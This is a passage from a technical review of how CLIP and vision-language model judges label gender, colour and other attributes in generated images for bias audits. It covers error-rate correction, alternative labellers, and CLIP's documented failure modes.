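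The correction also works even when the hand-labelled set has a different gender mix from the pictures under study. Measuring the gap between labelled and true shares once and subtracting it everywhere would be simpler, but that gap changes with the mix. In the Stable Diffusion test, CLIP overstated women by 1.7 points for "an individual" and by 0.8 for "a person", although its error rates were similar. Dividing by the error rates corrects both figures. A researcher can therefore hand-label extra pictures of the rarer gender, provided that CLIP is as likely to mislabel them as any others of that gender.

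### Pictures that show no readable gender

The formula does not account for pictures that show neither a man nor a woman. Teo and colleagues' prompts asked for a face, so they had to discard only 1 per cent of their Stable Diffusion pictures. Lyu and colleagues used prompts closer to those of an ordinary audit. They wrote prompts such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer" from 100 words for professions, personality traits, activities, objects and places. They made 20 pictures for each word with each of the three generators, 6,000 in all. The two people who labelled the pictures had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 before they discussed their disagreements.

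They could not determine a gender in 12.48 per cent of the pictures, but CLIP gave all of these pictures one. Some showed several people, some showed nobody, and some showed a person from behind or with a blurred face. The share was 18.3 per cent for Stable Diffusion XL, about 12 per cent for Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and 7.2 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3.

The Stable Diffusion XL pictures show why the correction can't deal with people whose gender is unreadable. Women made up 15.8 per cent of the people whose gender was readable. Teo and colleagues found that their classifiers split unreadable pictures about evenly between the two labels. If CLIP did the same here, it would label 22.5 per cent of all the pictures "female". Correcting that figure with the right error rates would give 22.8 per cent, slightly further from the true 15.8.

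The unreadable pictures probably affect the bias scores from the previous section too. CLIP's labels understated the score for all three generators, by 8.8 per cent for Stable Diffusion XL, 4.0 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.9 per cent for Dreamlike. Unreadable pictures would lower the scores if they fall on both sides and make lopsided prompts look more balanced. Stable Diffusion XL also had the most unreadable pictures, which is consistent with this explanation.

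### Keeping only the confident labels

One remedy is to discard pictures that CLIP labels with low confidence. CLIP-Prob, one of the seven detectors in the study, removes pictures without a detectable face, then those where neither caption gets a probability of at least 90 per cent. With two captions and the usual scale factor of 100, this requires a margin of about 0.022 between the captions' cosine similarities. The table compares CLIP-Prob with four of the other methods that Lyu and colleagues tested. "Clear" pictures are those in which people could determine a gender.

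| Method | Clear pictures kept | Unreadable pictures discarded | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 100% | 0% | 97.5% | 90.2% |
| CLIP-Prob (face detection and 90% cut-off) | 19.1% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 94.3% |
| CLIP-Uncertain (extra caption for uncertain gender) | 66.2% | 45.1% | 96.5% | 37.4% |
| FairFace | 98.4% | 71.6% | 98.7% | 88.3% |
| CLIP-Enhance | 97.5% | 82.9% | 99.0% | 92.4% |

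CLIP-Prob removed nearly all the unreadable pictures, and the labels it kept were more accurate than CLIP's labels overall. But it also threw away 80.9 per cent of the clear pictures (4,244). The cut-off probably caused most of this loss, since FairFace also depends on finding a face and lost under 2 per cent.

CLIP-Prob overstated the bias of all three generators, by 9.0 per cent for Stable Diffusion XL, 8.8 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3 and 26.95 per cent for Dreamlike. As a result, it ranked Dreamlike as the second least biased, although Dreamlike was the least biased by hand labels.

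Part of that result may come from having fewer pictures, rather than from which pictures CLIP finds easy. CLIP-Prob kept only about 1,000 of the 6,000 pictures, or between three and four for each prompt and generator, and the bias score rises when there are fewer pictures per prompt. A generator that drew men and women with equal probability would score about 0.18 with 20 pictures per prompt and about 0.38 with four, because the numbers rarely come out exactly even. A generator that draws nearly all men has little room to score higher, so losing pictures raises the score of the most balanced generator most, here Dreamlike. A researcher who uses a cut-off should therefore compare generators on equal numbers of pictures per prompt and report how many pictures of each kind the cut-off removed.

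CLIP-Uncertain, the three-caption method of Bansal and colleagues described in the previous section, discarded a third of the clear pictures, kept more than half of the unreadable ones, and labelled only 37.4 per cent of women correctly. Adding a caption for doubtful cases did not make CLIP pick out the pictures that people found doubtful.

### Finding the person first

Lyu and colleagues concluded that CLIP is good at telling men from women but bad at recognizing when an image doesn't show a person's gender, so their method, CLIP-Enhance, uses other programs for the second task.

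1. A face detector looks for a face. If it finds none, the method discards the picture.
2. An object detector, YOLOv8, draws a box around each person. If the second-largest box is more than half the size of the largest, the method discards the picture, because it isn't clear who the subject is.
3. A program crops the picture to the main person.
4. CLIP chooses between "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female".

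The bias scores were 0.756, 0.721 and 0.628, against 0.752, 0.730 and 0.631 by hand labels, so the errors were 0.53, 1.23 and 0.47 per cent, and the ranking is right. The improvement also holds for individual prompts. Lyu and colleagues scored each prompt from −1 for all women to +1 for all men. CLIP alone was off from the true score by 0.10 to 0.15 on average, depending on the generator, and CLIP-Enhance was off by 0.05 to 0.07.

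Those figures probably make the method look slightly better than it is, because Lyu and colleagues designed it after studying the errors on the 6,000 pictures and then tested it on the same pictures. It also still mislabels 7.6 per cent of women and only about 1 per cent of men, so it will understate the share of women in professions where they are common. The Rogan-Gladen formula removes this kind of error. Lyu and colleagues didn't combine the two, but a researcher could do so by filtering and cropping first, measuring the error rates on a hand-labelled sample of the remaining pictures, and then correcting the totals.

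Filtering does limit the result to the share of women among pictures with one clearly visible person. If a generator tended to draw women from the front and men from behind, removing pictures without a visible face would raise the share of women, and even perfectly accurate labels would not reveal the increase.

### More than two values, and error rates that differ

Teo et al. and Lyu et al. tested only attributes with two values, whereas Li and Chen's backgrounds have three and GenEval's colours have ten. In their supplement, Teo et al. show how to extend the correction to more than two values. A confusion matrix $A$, with one column for each true value, relates the true shares $p$ to the labelled shares $m$ by $m = A\,p$, so $p = A^{-1}m$. They did not test this because they lacked labelled data.

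The amount of hand-labelling grows quickly with the number of values. Two values have two error rates to measure, three have six, and ten colours have 90. The researcher also needs enough hand-labelled pictures of every colour, including the rare ones. When CLIP often confuses two colours, inverting the matrix turns small errors in the rates into large errors in the shares. The correction also doesn't change the label of any individual picture, so it can't be applied directly to an agreement curve, which depends on pairs of labels.

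Correcting CLIP's labels also requires error rates that hold for the pictures in question, and this has to be checked for each new set. Teo and colleagues found CLIP more accurate on women than on men, at 99.8 against 97.5 per cent, but Lyu and colleagues found it less accurate on women, at 90.2 against 97.5 per cent. The two groups used different versions of CLIP, and the close-up celebrity portraits used by Teo and colleagues are easier to label than Lyu and colleagues' pictures of people at work. In the pictures that Lyu and colleagues labelled as clear, 27.4 per cent of the people are women, and at their error rates CLIP would find 26.6 per cent. Correcting that figure with the rates from the celebrity portraits would give 24.8 per cent, roughly tripling the error.

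There may be cheaper ways to get those rates than paying annotators. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) treats the prompt as the true label. The researchers prompted two recent generators, FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, for groups in which everyone had the same race and gender, such as "a group of three Black women". They cropped 1,832 faces from the images and used them to test FairFace, CLIP and DeepFace, another face classifier. This costs almost nothing, but a generator's failure to follow the prompt counts as a classifier error. Faces from prompts that specify race and gender may also be more stereotyped, and so easier to classify, than faces from neutral prompts.

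Some recent work on text does carry the uncertainty in the error rates through to the result. Researchers who classify texts call the Rogan-Gladen formula the adjusted count. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models, uses it to correct a model judge's verdicts, and resamples both the hand-labelled data and the test data so that the intervals reflect the uncertainty from each. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) points out that the adjusted count assumes the error rates are the same in every group compared.

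*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how wrong a comparison can be when that assumption fails. In one test, a language model graded the biology answers of two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the correction amplified the mismatch. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to show which model was more accurate.

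That judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, with a sensitivity and specificity that added up to 1.09, where 1 is chance and 2 is perfect. For gender, CLIP's two rates add up to 1.88 in the audit by Lyu and colleagues and 1.97 on the celebrity portraits, so the formula magnifies mistakes in the rates by at most 14 per cent. The magnification could be much greater for an attribute that CLIP labels less accurately. Fiedler recommends measuring the rates separately for each model compared and reporting them with intervals. For image generators, that means labelling a new batch of images by hand for every generator, at least until CLIP's rates have turned out to be the same for several generators.

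## The case for replacing CLIP as the labeller

Researchers use CLIP to avoid labelling pictures by hand, so it loses much of its appeal if they have to hand-label a batch for every new generator. Correcting the totals also doesn't fix the individual labels, and CLIP still can't label a picture as having no readable attribute. Some researchers have therefore replaced CLIP's labels with labels from a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that accepts pictures as well as text, from classifiers they trained, or from paid people. Others measure bias without labelling any pictures.

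### Asking a question about the picture

To label a car's colour with a VLM, a researcher gives the model the picture and asks it to choose the colour from a fixed list that includes "unclear". A program stores the one-word answer as the label. Researchers call a VLM used this way a judge.

CLIP represents the whole picture as one vector. Most VLMs pass many vectors to the language model, roughly one for each small patch, and the language model processes them together with the question. The answer to a question about a car's colour can therefore depend mainly on the patches that show the car. VLMs are also trained to follow instructions, so they can reply "unclear" when no colour fits.

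Chen, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators*, compared CLIP and VLMs with human ratings of how well 800 pictures from five older generators matched their prompts. Similarities from the small CLIP model that Li and Chen used had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. Each VLM's score for a picture was its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the picture showed the prompt. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, reached 0.75, but Molmo-7B reached only 0.54, so the choice of judge matters. The test probably overstates the VLMs' advantage for labelling, because whole prompts can include counts and spatial relations, which CLIP handles badly and which are harder than choosing among three colours for one car.

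### Colour labels from a VLM

*DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a VLM judge to study fast image generators. Developers often release a faster version of a generator, which needs, say, four denoising steps instead of thirty. Both versions may produce a good picture for "a photo of a car" but tend towards different colours. The study covered 14 pairs of slow and fast models. Each model produced 64 pictures for each of 192 prompts (48 objects in four wordings).

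The judge was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, which had to answer with one of 11 colours or "unclear". The 11 included grey, which GenEval's list for CLIP omits, and some of the clearest changes involved grey. With DMD2, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, the share of grey objects fell by 12 percentage points and the share of warm colours rose by 16. With a fast version of FLUX, the share of warm colours fell by 7 points.

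Yin and colleagues summarised each change as a total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares. If red goes from 50 to 70 per cent of cars, blue from 30 to 20 and grey from 20 to 10, the distance is (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20. Two samples from the same generator also differ by chance, so the raw distance is almost never zero. To estimate this noise floor, they repeatedly drew two samples from the slow model's own labels and measured the distance between them. They then subtracted the average from the raw distance.

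For fast versions of Stable Diffusion XL, the floor was about 0.15. LCM, the fast model that changed colours least, had a raw distance of 0.204, or 0.054 after subtracting the floor. NitroFusion had the largest adjusted distance, 0.303. In simulations with two identical distributions, the adjusted distance indicated a difference 56 per cent of the time. For claims about significance, the researchers therefore used half of the pictures to find which colours had become more or less common and the other half to measure by how much. This cut false alarms to about 5 per cent. Anyone comparing shares of CLIP labels faces the same sampling noise.

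Other VLMs gave much the same ranking of the 14 pairs. Naming a colour in the prompt reduced the distance by 74 to 90 per cent in the five pairs tested, so the judge did not produce large distances for every comparison.

The first human audit covered 300 pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and two of its fast versions, Turbo and LCM. Three people labelled each picture. The table reports Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters.

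| | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with a clear majority answer from people | 87% | 82% |
| Qwen's accuracy on those pictures | 91.2% | 87.0% |
| Accuracy if the other pictures count as errors | 79.3% | 71.3% |
| Pictures on which all three people gave the same answer | 62% | 54% |
| Fleiss' kappa between people | 0.71 | 0.64 |

People disagree a good deal about colour and background, which limits how accurate any labeller can appear. The colour figure is also slightly inflated, because the audit scored eight groups of colours, one of them "warm", so confusing yellow with orange presumably didn't count as a mistake. Among the backgrounds, Qwen did worst on urban scenes, and it mostly confused urban, natural and abstract settings with one another. Li and Chen's car backgrounds need a similar distinction.

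The "unclear" option helped less than one might expect. For 8 per cent of the audited pictures, most raters declined to name a colour, whereas Qwen left only about 3 per cent of the pictures from these generators without one in the main experiment. People could also answer "multicolour", which Qwen could not. The share of pictures without a background label was 12.5 per cent for Stable Diffusion XL and 5.5 per cent for DMD2. The background distance is 0.086 if those pictures are left out and 0.176 if "unclear" is counted as a background of its own.

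Like CLIP, a VLM judge needs a check that its error rates are the same for both generators in a comparison. Qwen's colour accuracy was 93.3 per cent on the slow model's pictures, 89.5 per cent on Turbo's and 90.7 per cent on LCM's. Yin and colleagues found no evidence of a real difference, but with so few pictures the gap for LCM could be as large as 10.6 points. In their simulation, an extra 10 points of error on one side created a false distance of 0.064, which is more than the whole distance they measured for LCM.

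A second audit, of 1,000 pictures from six pairs, supports the large changes but is inconclusive about the small ones. With human labels, the four largest distances were between 0.17 and 0.25, all clearly above zero and in the same order as with Qwen's labels. The distances for LCM and for Lightning, another fast model, were about 0.05, with intervals that included zero.

This is good evidence that a small VLM can label colours well enough to detect large changes. But Yin and colleagues didn't label the same pictures with CLIP, so the study doesn't show how much worse CLIP would have done.

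### Judging harder requirements

*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a VLM for a wider range of questions. It has 600 prompts, each with up to ten requirements. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model from Google, decides whether the picture meets each requirement and gives a reason. The paper also compares several judges with the majority vote of five people on 1,200 combinations of picture and requirement.

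| Judge | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa | Rank correlation over ten generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, against the other four | 94.8% | 0.78 | – |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Open model trained on Gemini's answers | 83% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76% | 0.21 | 0.90 |

Based on the kappas, chance alone would have produced about 70 per cent agreement, so 76 per cent is a poor result. The judge that achieved it still ranked the ten generators almost as people did, so a good ranking, including one from CLIP, is weak evidence that the individual labels are right.

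Wang and colleagues found Qwen2.5-VL-72B reasonably good at colours and facial expressions but unreliable on grammar and physical contact. A much smaller version of the model labelled colours well in DefaultShift, so the difference in results is probably due to the difficulty of the questions. Gemini also agreed with people more on some kinds of question than others: 89 per cent of requirements about attributes such as colour, number and material (kappa 0.63), but only 80 per cent of those that needed logical reasoning (kappa 0.36). People also agreed with one another less on the harder requirements.

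Gemini's 0.63 is higher than the 0.45 that GenEval's CLIP pipeline achieved in its colour task, but part of the gap may come from clearer pictures or clearer questions. Kappa between people was also higher, at 0.79 for the attribute requirements against 0.55 for GenEval's colours.

Repeatability is a fair reason to prefer CLIP, whose weights are open, to Gemini, but a weak reason to prefer it to open VLMs. Yin and colleagues recorded the exact revision of Qwen they used, and Wang's group trained its open judge on about 300,000 of Gemini's judgements so that other researchers could run it themselves.

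### Trained classifiers and paid annotators

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, objected to labelling gender at all, on the grounds that appearance doesn't determine a person's gender. They instead counted how often the people in the pictures wore each of 15 items, such as a tie, a dress or boots, when the prompt began with "a woman" and when it began with "a man". The GEP score (for gender presentation differences) is the average absolute difference in frequency between the two sets of pictures.

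Choosing the best caption from a list doesn't suit this task, because one person can wear a shirt, a tie and a hat at once. The researchers also describe giving CLIP a choice between "a dress" and "not a dress" as ineffective. They first tried the average similarity between the pictures and the phrase "a dress", then a calibrated version that subtracted the similarity to "an object".

Even the calibrated score depended on who was wearing the item. Pictures with jeans scored 0.040 higher than pictures without them, but women in jeans scored 0.013 higher than men in jeans. As a result, a group of women with three out of four in jeans scored about the same as a group of men all in jeans.

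Their solution was to train a classifier for each item, using only text.

1. They wrote 48 captions that mention the item, such as "a woman in jeans riding a bike", and 48 without it, such as "a woman riding a bike".
2. CLIP's text encoder turned the captions into vectors.
3. A logistic regression learned a weight for each entry of the vectors, so that a weighted sum separated the two sets.
4. The researchers applied the same weights to the vectors of generated pictures. This works because CLIP's training places pictures near the captions that describe them.

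They averaged ten such classifiers per item and had people label pictures from three generators. Each generator had two GEP scores, one for prompts that named an item of clothing and one for prompts that didn't. The six scores from the classifiers' labels ranked in the same order as those from human labels. The rank correlation was 1.00, compared with 0.47 for raw similarity and 0.73 for calibrated similarity.

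The improvement on individual pictures was smaller. The chance that a picture with an item scored higher than one without it rose from 0.86 to 0.89 for Stable Diffusion. For the DALL-E 2 prompts that named an item, the classifiers ordered the 15 items slightly worse than raw similarity did. This approach also keeps CLIP's image encoder and replaces only the comparison with captions, so it can't recover information the encoder loses.

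The GEP study also weakens the argument that human labelling costs too much. It paid $0.17 for ten yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a picture shows a person in a dress, and collected three judgements per picture and item. At that rate, asking one such question about each of the 4,000 pictures in the earlier estimate for Li and Chen's car experiment would cost about $200, compared with $12,000 at GenEval's rate. The human labels weren't perfectly consistent here either, as some annotators counted T-shirts as shirts and some confused jeans with other denim.

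Zhang and colleagues used clothing labels to study stereotypes without assigning a gender to anyone in a picture. They compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a lawyer" with its pictures of "a male lawyer" and "a female lawyer", using four items including ties and glasses. By human labels, the unspecified lawyers differed from the male lawyers by 0.13 and from the female lawyers by 0.35, so they dressed more like the men. Each group had only 20 pictures.

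### Measuring bias without labels

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) went further and assigned no demographic label to any picture. They argue that the people in generated pictures are fictional and so have no gender or ethnicity for a labeller to discover. According to their explanation on Hugging Face, which hosts their demonstration, they instead generated portraits from prompts that combined words for ethnicity and gender with "person at work", then grouped the pictures by visual similarity.

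The resulting clusters show which visual features go with which words in the prompts, and pictures of professions can then be compared with them. In more than 96,000 pictures from three systems, Luccioni and colleagues found that features associated with whiteness and masculinity were over-represented. The method still depends on the model that turns pictures into vectors, and a model trained to answer questions about pictures separated the identity words better than CLIP did.

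Other researchers compare the generator's internal representations of different prompts. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) used neutral, feminine and masculine versions of the same prompts. In all three versions of Stable Diffusion it tested, the neutral prompts were closer to the masculine ones, both in the text encoder's output and during denoising. *SCALEX* (2025) similarly tests whether the activations for "a doctor" lie closer to those for "male" or "female". Neither comparison requires labelling the gender shown in a finished picture.

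These methods suit gender better than colour, because a generated person may have no gender for a label to get wrong, whereas a generated car does have a colour. A researcher who wants to know how many cars are red has to count them, and clusters need names before the researcher can use them for this. *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024) automates the naming by using models to propose the categories as well as sort the pictures. For pictures of people at work, the main direction of bias it found matched people's judgement 72.3 per cent of the time.

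### Improving CLIP's scores instead

Researchers who want to keep CLIP have responded by changing how they use it. *RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses: captions compete with one another, and a single vector blurs small details. It scores each attribute separately, using a pair of captions, "This is a photo of" the attribute and "This is a photo without" it. It also uses the vectors that CLIP computes for patches of the picture and normally discards.

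On labelled celebrity photographs from CelebA, this raised accuracy from 79.44 to 79.75 per cent. The gain was larger in the gap between the scores for pictures with and without an attribute, especially for details such as eyeglasses. But the captions containing "without" use the kind of negation that Zhang and colleagues found ineffective. Lu and colleagues admit that CLIP handles negation badly and argue that the scores only need to differ in the right direction. They tested this with "young" and "not young", and the score fell steadily from babies to elderly people.

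Their strongest argument is that the method takes less computation, about 20 billion arithmetic operations per picture compared with 107 billion to 4.4 trillion for the five question-answering models they list. They didn't compare its accuracy with that of any of those models, and they present it as a complement to VLM judges, which they rate as stronger on questions that combine several conditions. The difference in computation may not matter much for labelling colours, since Yin's group was able to label 12,288 pictures per generator with a VLM.

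Training helped far more than the new scoring method. When Lu's group tuned the wording of the captions on 1,000 labelled CelebA pictures, accuracy rose from 79.75 to 87.46 per cent. That gain applies to the attributes used in the tuning, so researchers would need labelled pictures of any new attribute before measuring it.

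## Which images CLIP mislabels, and why

Correcting or replacing CLIP's labels takes more work than using them unchanged, and whether that work is worthwhile depends on which pictures CLIP gets wrong. Most of the mistakes that researchers have documented follow from how CLIP compares a picture with a caption, so they are concentrated in particular kinds of picture and caption. A researcher therefore can't measure the error rates once and allow for them everywhere, as would be possible if the mistakes were random.

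### Colours from the wrong object

Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, placed photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side and tested whether CLIP could identify the colour of one of them. For a lemon next to an aubergine, CLIP had to complete the caption "In this picture, the color of the lemon is" with red, yellow, purple, green or orange. CLIP chose the right colour for 92.9 per cent of pictures showing a single object, but for only 1.1 per cent of those showing two. In 93.2 per cent of the two-object pictures, it chose the colour of the other object, such as purple for the lemon.

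Guessing among five colours would be right about 20 per cent of the time, so something pushes CLIP towards the wrong answer. Yamada and colleagues think that CLIP treats the picture and the caption as bags of concepts, with no record of which concept belongs to which. The picture contains a lemon, an aubergine, yellow and purple. The word "lemon" accounts for both the lemon and the yellow, because lemons are usually yellow. Adding "purple" accounts for part of the aubergine, so "purple lemon" covers more of the picture than "yellow lemon". They call this concept association bias.

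To break the usual link between object and colour, researchers used Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon, and discarded the bad pictures. CLIP named the colour of a single object correctly about 80 per cent of the time. With two objects, it named the right colour 43.6 per cent of the time and the other object's colour 51.7 per cent of the time. Cars come in many colours, so a generated street scene is probably closer to this test than to one using fruit in its natural colours. If a red car stands next to a green bus, CLIP might label the car "green" about as often as "red".

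Moving the objects around, changing their relative sizes and rewording the caption made little difference. Nine CLIP image encoders of different sizes all failed the original test, getting between 1 and 12 per cent of colours right, while other kinds of model did better.

| Model | One object: right colour | Two objects: right colour | Two objects: the other object's colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92.9% | 1.1% | 93.2% |
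| BLIP-2, comparing two vectors as CLIP does | 84.4% | 13.8% | 84.0% |
| BLIP-2, processing picture and caption together | 92.5% | 33.0% | 62.7% |
| BLIP-2 with a language model | 98.4% | 60.4% | 37.7% |
| OFA, trained only to generate its output piece by piece | 87.9% | 85.5% | 7.8% |

Models that let the words and the picture interact more take the colour from the wrong object less often. This favours VLM judges over CLIP, although an early VLM, the version of BLIP-2 with a language model, still gave the wrong object's colour more than a third of the time.

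Image generators can also match attributes to the right objects when CLIP can't. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Clark and Jaini (2023) added noise to a picture and had a diffusion model remove it once with each candidate caption. They labelled the picture with the caption that produced the most accurate restoration. Each test picture showed two simple shapes and came with two captions, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

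| Question | Imagen | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this colour in the picture at all? | 96% | 85% | 94% |
| "Yellow sphere and gray cube", or the colours the other way round? | 100% | 85% | 54% |
| Is the sphere yellow or gray? | 73% | 59% | 53% |

CLIP can detect that yellow and grey are both present but not which one belongs to the sphere. Only the last row resembles attribute labelling, and the generators' lead is much smaller there. Imagen, a Google model, often gave the colour of the larger object. The method is also slow, typically needing tens of denoising passes per caption, so Clark and Jaini present it as a way to study generators, not as a practical labeller.

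Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found that CLIP's image vectors record which object has which colour. They trained simple linear classifiers on the vectors of two-object pictures to predict the colour or other attribute of a named object. The classifiers were right 95 to 99 per cent of the time, even for combinations of object and attribute that were not in their training data. Classifiers trained on the text vectors did slightly better. But CLIP chose the true caption over one with the attributes swapped only 50 to 58 per cent of the time. So the information is in both vectors, and comparing them by cosine similarity loses it.

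CLIP's training does little to teach it which attributes belong to which object. It is trained to match each image to its own caption among those in the batch, and a batch hardly ever contains a second caption with the same objects and swapped colours. Gurung et al. (2025) add that captions often mention only the most prominent object or too few of its attributes, and a bag of words, ignoring word order, is enough to match such captions to their images.

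Koishigarina and colleagues corrected many of these errors by learning one matrix that adjusts the text vectors before they are compared with the image vectors. On their synthetic pictures, accuracy rose to between 94 and 97 per cent. On real photographs from SugarCrepe, a test in which the wrong caption differs only slightly from the right one, it rose from 62 to 74 per cent for captions with swapped words. The matrix made CLIP slightly worse at ordinary labelling of single objects. A researcher with some labelled pictures could also train a classifier directly on the image vectors. Training on captions alone, as Zhang and colleagues did for clothing, may not work as well here, because the weights of the text and image classifiers pointed in quite different directions before the adjustment (cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.20).

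Newer CLIP-style models still have trouble matching colours to objects. The main ones are OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on public web data, and Google's SigLIP, which scores each image and text pair separately instead of as a multiple-choice question. *Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) tested 20 models from the CLIP and SigLIP families on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, keeping only those in which an object detector and a VLM confirmed the objects and colours. Every model had this trouble, though the SigLIP models did better than the CLIP models. Captions that repeated an object or a colour, such as one with two red cubes, also misled the models.

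The colour errors were worse in realistic scenes than on plain white backgrounds, which matters for audits because most prompts ask for a scene. About 68 per cent of the generator's two-object pictures on white passed the checks on objects and background, but only 26 per cent also passed the colour check. A researcher who used CLIP to find these colour failures would be relying on it for the task it does worst.

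*No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that on SugarCrepe, a mid-sized SigLIP model picks the right caption 95.3 per cent of the time when the wrong one names a different object, but 71.5 per cent of the time when the wrong one swaps two attributes. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the second result is far too low to rely on for labelling. The paper also proposes a retraining method that directs more of the model's attention to the object the caption names.

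The best remedy that doesn't require retraining is to remove the other objects before CLIP encodes the picture, as GenEval does by turning everything outside the object grey. Removing them afterwards fails because the encoder has already mixed information from across the picture. When Yamada and colleagues averaged only the parts of CLIP's output that corresponded to the left half of the picture, accuracy for the left-hand object fell from 41.7 to 20.9 per cent, which is what guessing would give.

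Cropping doesn't make CLIP good at fine distinctions. In *FG-OVD*, a test on small regions of pictures, a model must pick the true caption from several that differ in a word for colour, material or another attribute. *MulCLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP models retrained for detailed captions got 17 to 19 per cent right on the hardest questions and 66 to 74 per cent on the easiest. Telling a red car from a blue one is easier than most of these questions, so the scores are stronger evidence of trouble with subtle attributes than with basic colours.

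### Wording, rare words and overlapping captions

Rewording a caption changes its CLIP similarity to a picture even when the meaning stays the same. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) measured this on 40,000 photographs with human captions. For CLIP ViT-B/16, such rewording moved the similarity by 0.008 on average. Replacing a colour word with a wrong one lowered it by 0.015, about twice as much.

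It helps to give all the candidate captions the same form. If one is "a red car" and another is "a photo showing a car that is blue", some of the margin comes from the phrasing. In Lee's results, CLIP scored the original caption above one with a wrong object, colour or number 86.6 per cent of the time, but only 74.7 per cent when the wrong caption was also phrased differently. Averaging over several templates, which the first section described, reduces this effect.

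CLIP's accuracy also depends on which kind of word is wrong. It rejected a wrong object 95.5 per cent of the time, a wrong colour 82.7 per cent and a wrong number 66.5 per cent. The largest OpenCLIP model was better on all three, at about 96, 89 and 76 per cent, but it also did best on objects and worst on numbers.

Lee also found that SigLIP models scored close to chance, even when the wrong caption named a different object, and attributed this to how SigLIP learns. That explanation is hard to believe, because SigLIP rejects captions that name the wrong object 95.3 per cent of the time on SugarCrepe, which uses everyday photographs too. Sbrolli and colleagues also rank SigLIP above CLIP. Lee may have given the SigLIP models text in the wrong format, so the low scores are weak evidence against using SigLIP as a labeller.

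CLIP can mislabel pictures of things whose names were common in its training captions, and it can do well on some rare names. *VL-Taboo* (Vogel, Shvetsova and colleagues, 2022) compared how often each ImageNet class name appears in the 400 million captions that trained one OpenCLIP model with the share of that class's pictures that the model labelled correctly. "Crane" appeared about 103,000 times and "nail" 389,000 times, but the model recognised none of the crane pictures and 2 per cent of the nail pictures. It recognised 86 per cent of the pictures of the jacamar, a tropical bird whose name appeared only 87 times.

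The frequent names were ambiguous, since a crane can be a bird or a machine and a nail can be hardware or part of a finger, while the jacamar looks distinctive and its name has one meaning. Attribute words can be ambiguous too. "A light car" could be pale or not heavy, and "an orange van" could be a van that sells fruit. "A pale car" avoids the first problem, and a researcher can find others by looking at the pictures that CLIP gives each label.

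CLIP also gives more weight to an object's name than to the words that describe it. According to *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025), CLIP makes little use of details such as "fluffy tails" or "blue eyes". Vogel and colleagues found that adding descriptions to a class name improved CLIP's accuracy at first, but adding more eventually lowered it below that of the name alone. Attribute captions usually name the same object and differ in only one descriptive word, so choosing between them depends on the words CLIP weights least.

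That word's position matters too. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) put up to five copies of "This is a photo." in front of detailed captions and measured how often a model could find the matching picture. The extra sentences made CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 worse, even when the whole caption fitted within the model's length limit. Appending ", male" or ", female" to a long prompt, as Li and Chen did for portraits, therefore puts the only informative word where it probably has the least influence. A short caption with the attribute near the beginning is safer.

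Some sets of captions offer no single right answer. A car on a city street matches both "a car in a city" and "a car on a road", so the label depends on which feature dominates the picture's vector. "A big car" and "a medium car" are worse, because they compare the car with something outside the picture. CLIP struggles with size even when both objects are in the picture. In Clark and Jaini's test, it chose correctly between "a small sphere and a large cube" and the reverse 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Better models and extra templates can't fix captions that overlap. The researcher has to rewrite them so that only one can be true of a picture, and check that people agree on which one it is.

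### Captions that mention what is absent

To check whether people in generated portraits have beards, a researcher might give CLIP the captions "a man with a beard" and "a man without a beard". But both captions contain "beard", and the word "without" has little effect on how CLIP matches a caption to an image.

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, asked CLIP to choose among four descriptions of each picture. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82 per cent of the time when the correct description named something in the picture, and 3 per cent of the time when it named something absent. Guessing would have given 25 per cent. For a photograph of a dog without a cat, the right answer might be "This image does not include a cat", and a wrong one "This image does not include a dog". If CLIP disregards "not", the second sentence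 matches the picture better because it mentions the dog.

Both beard captions mention a beard, so their similarities to an image will be close together, and the label will depend on small differences that may have little to do with beards. CLIP could easily label a bearded man "without a beard".

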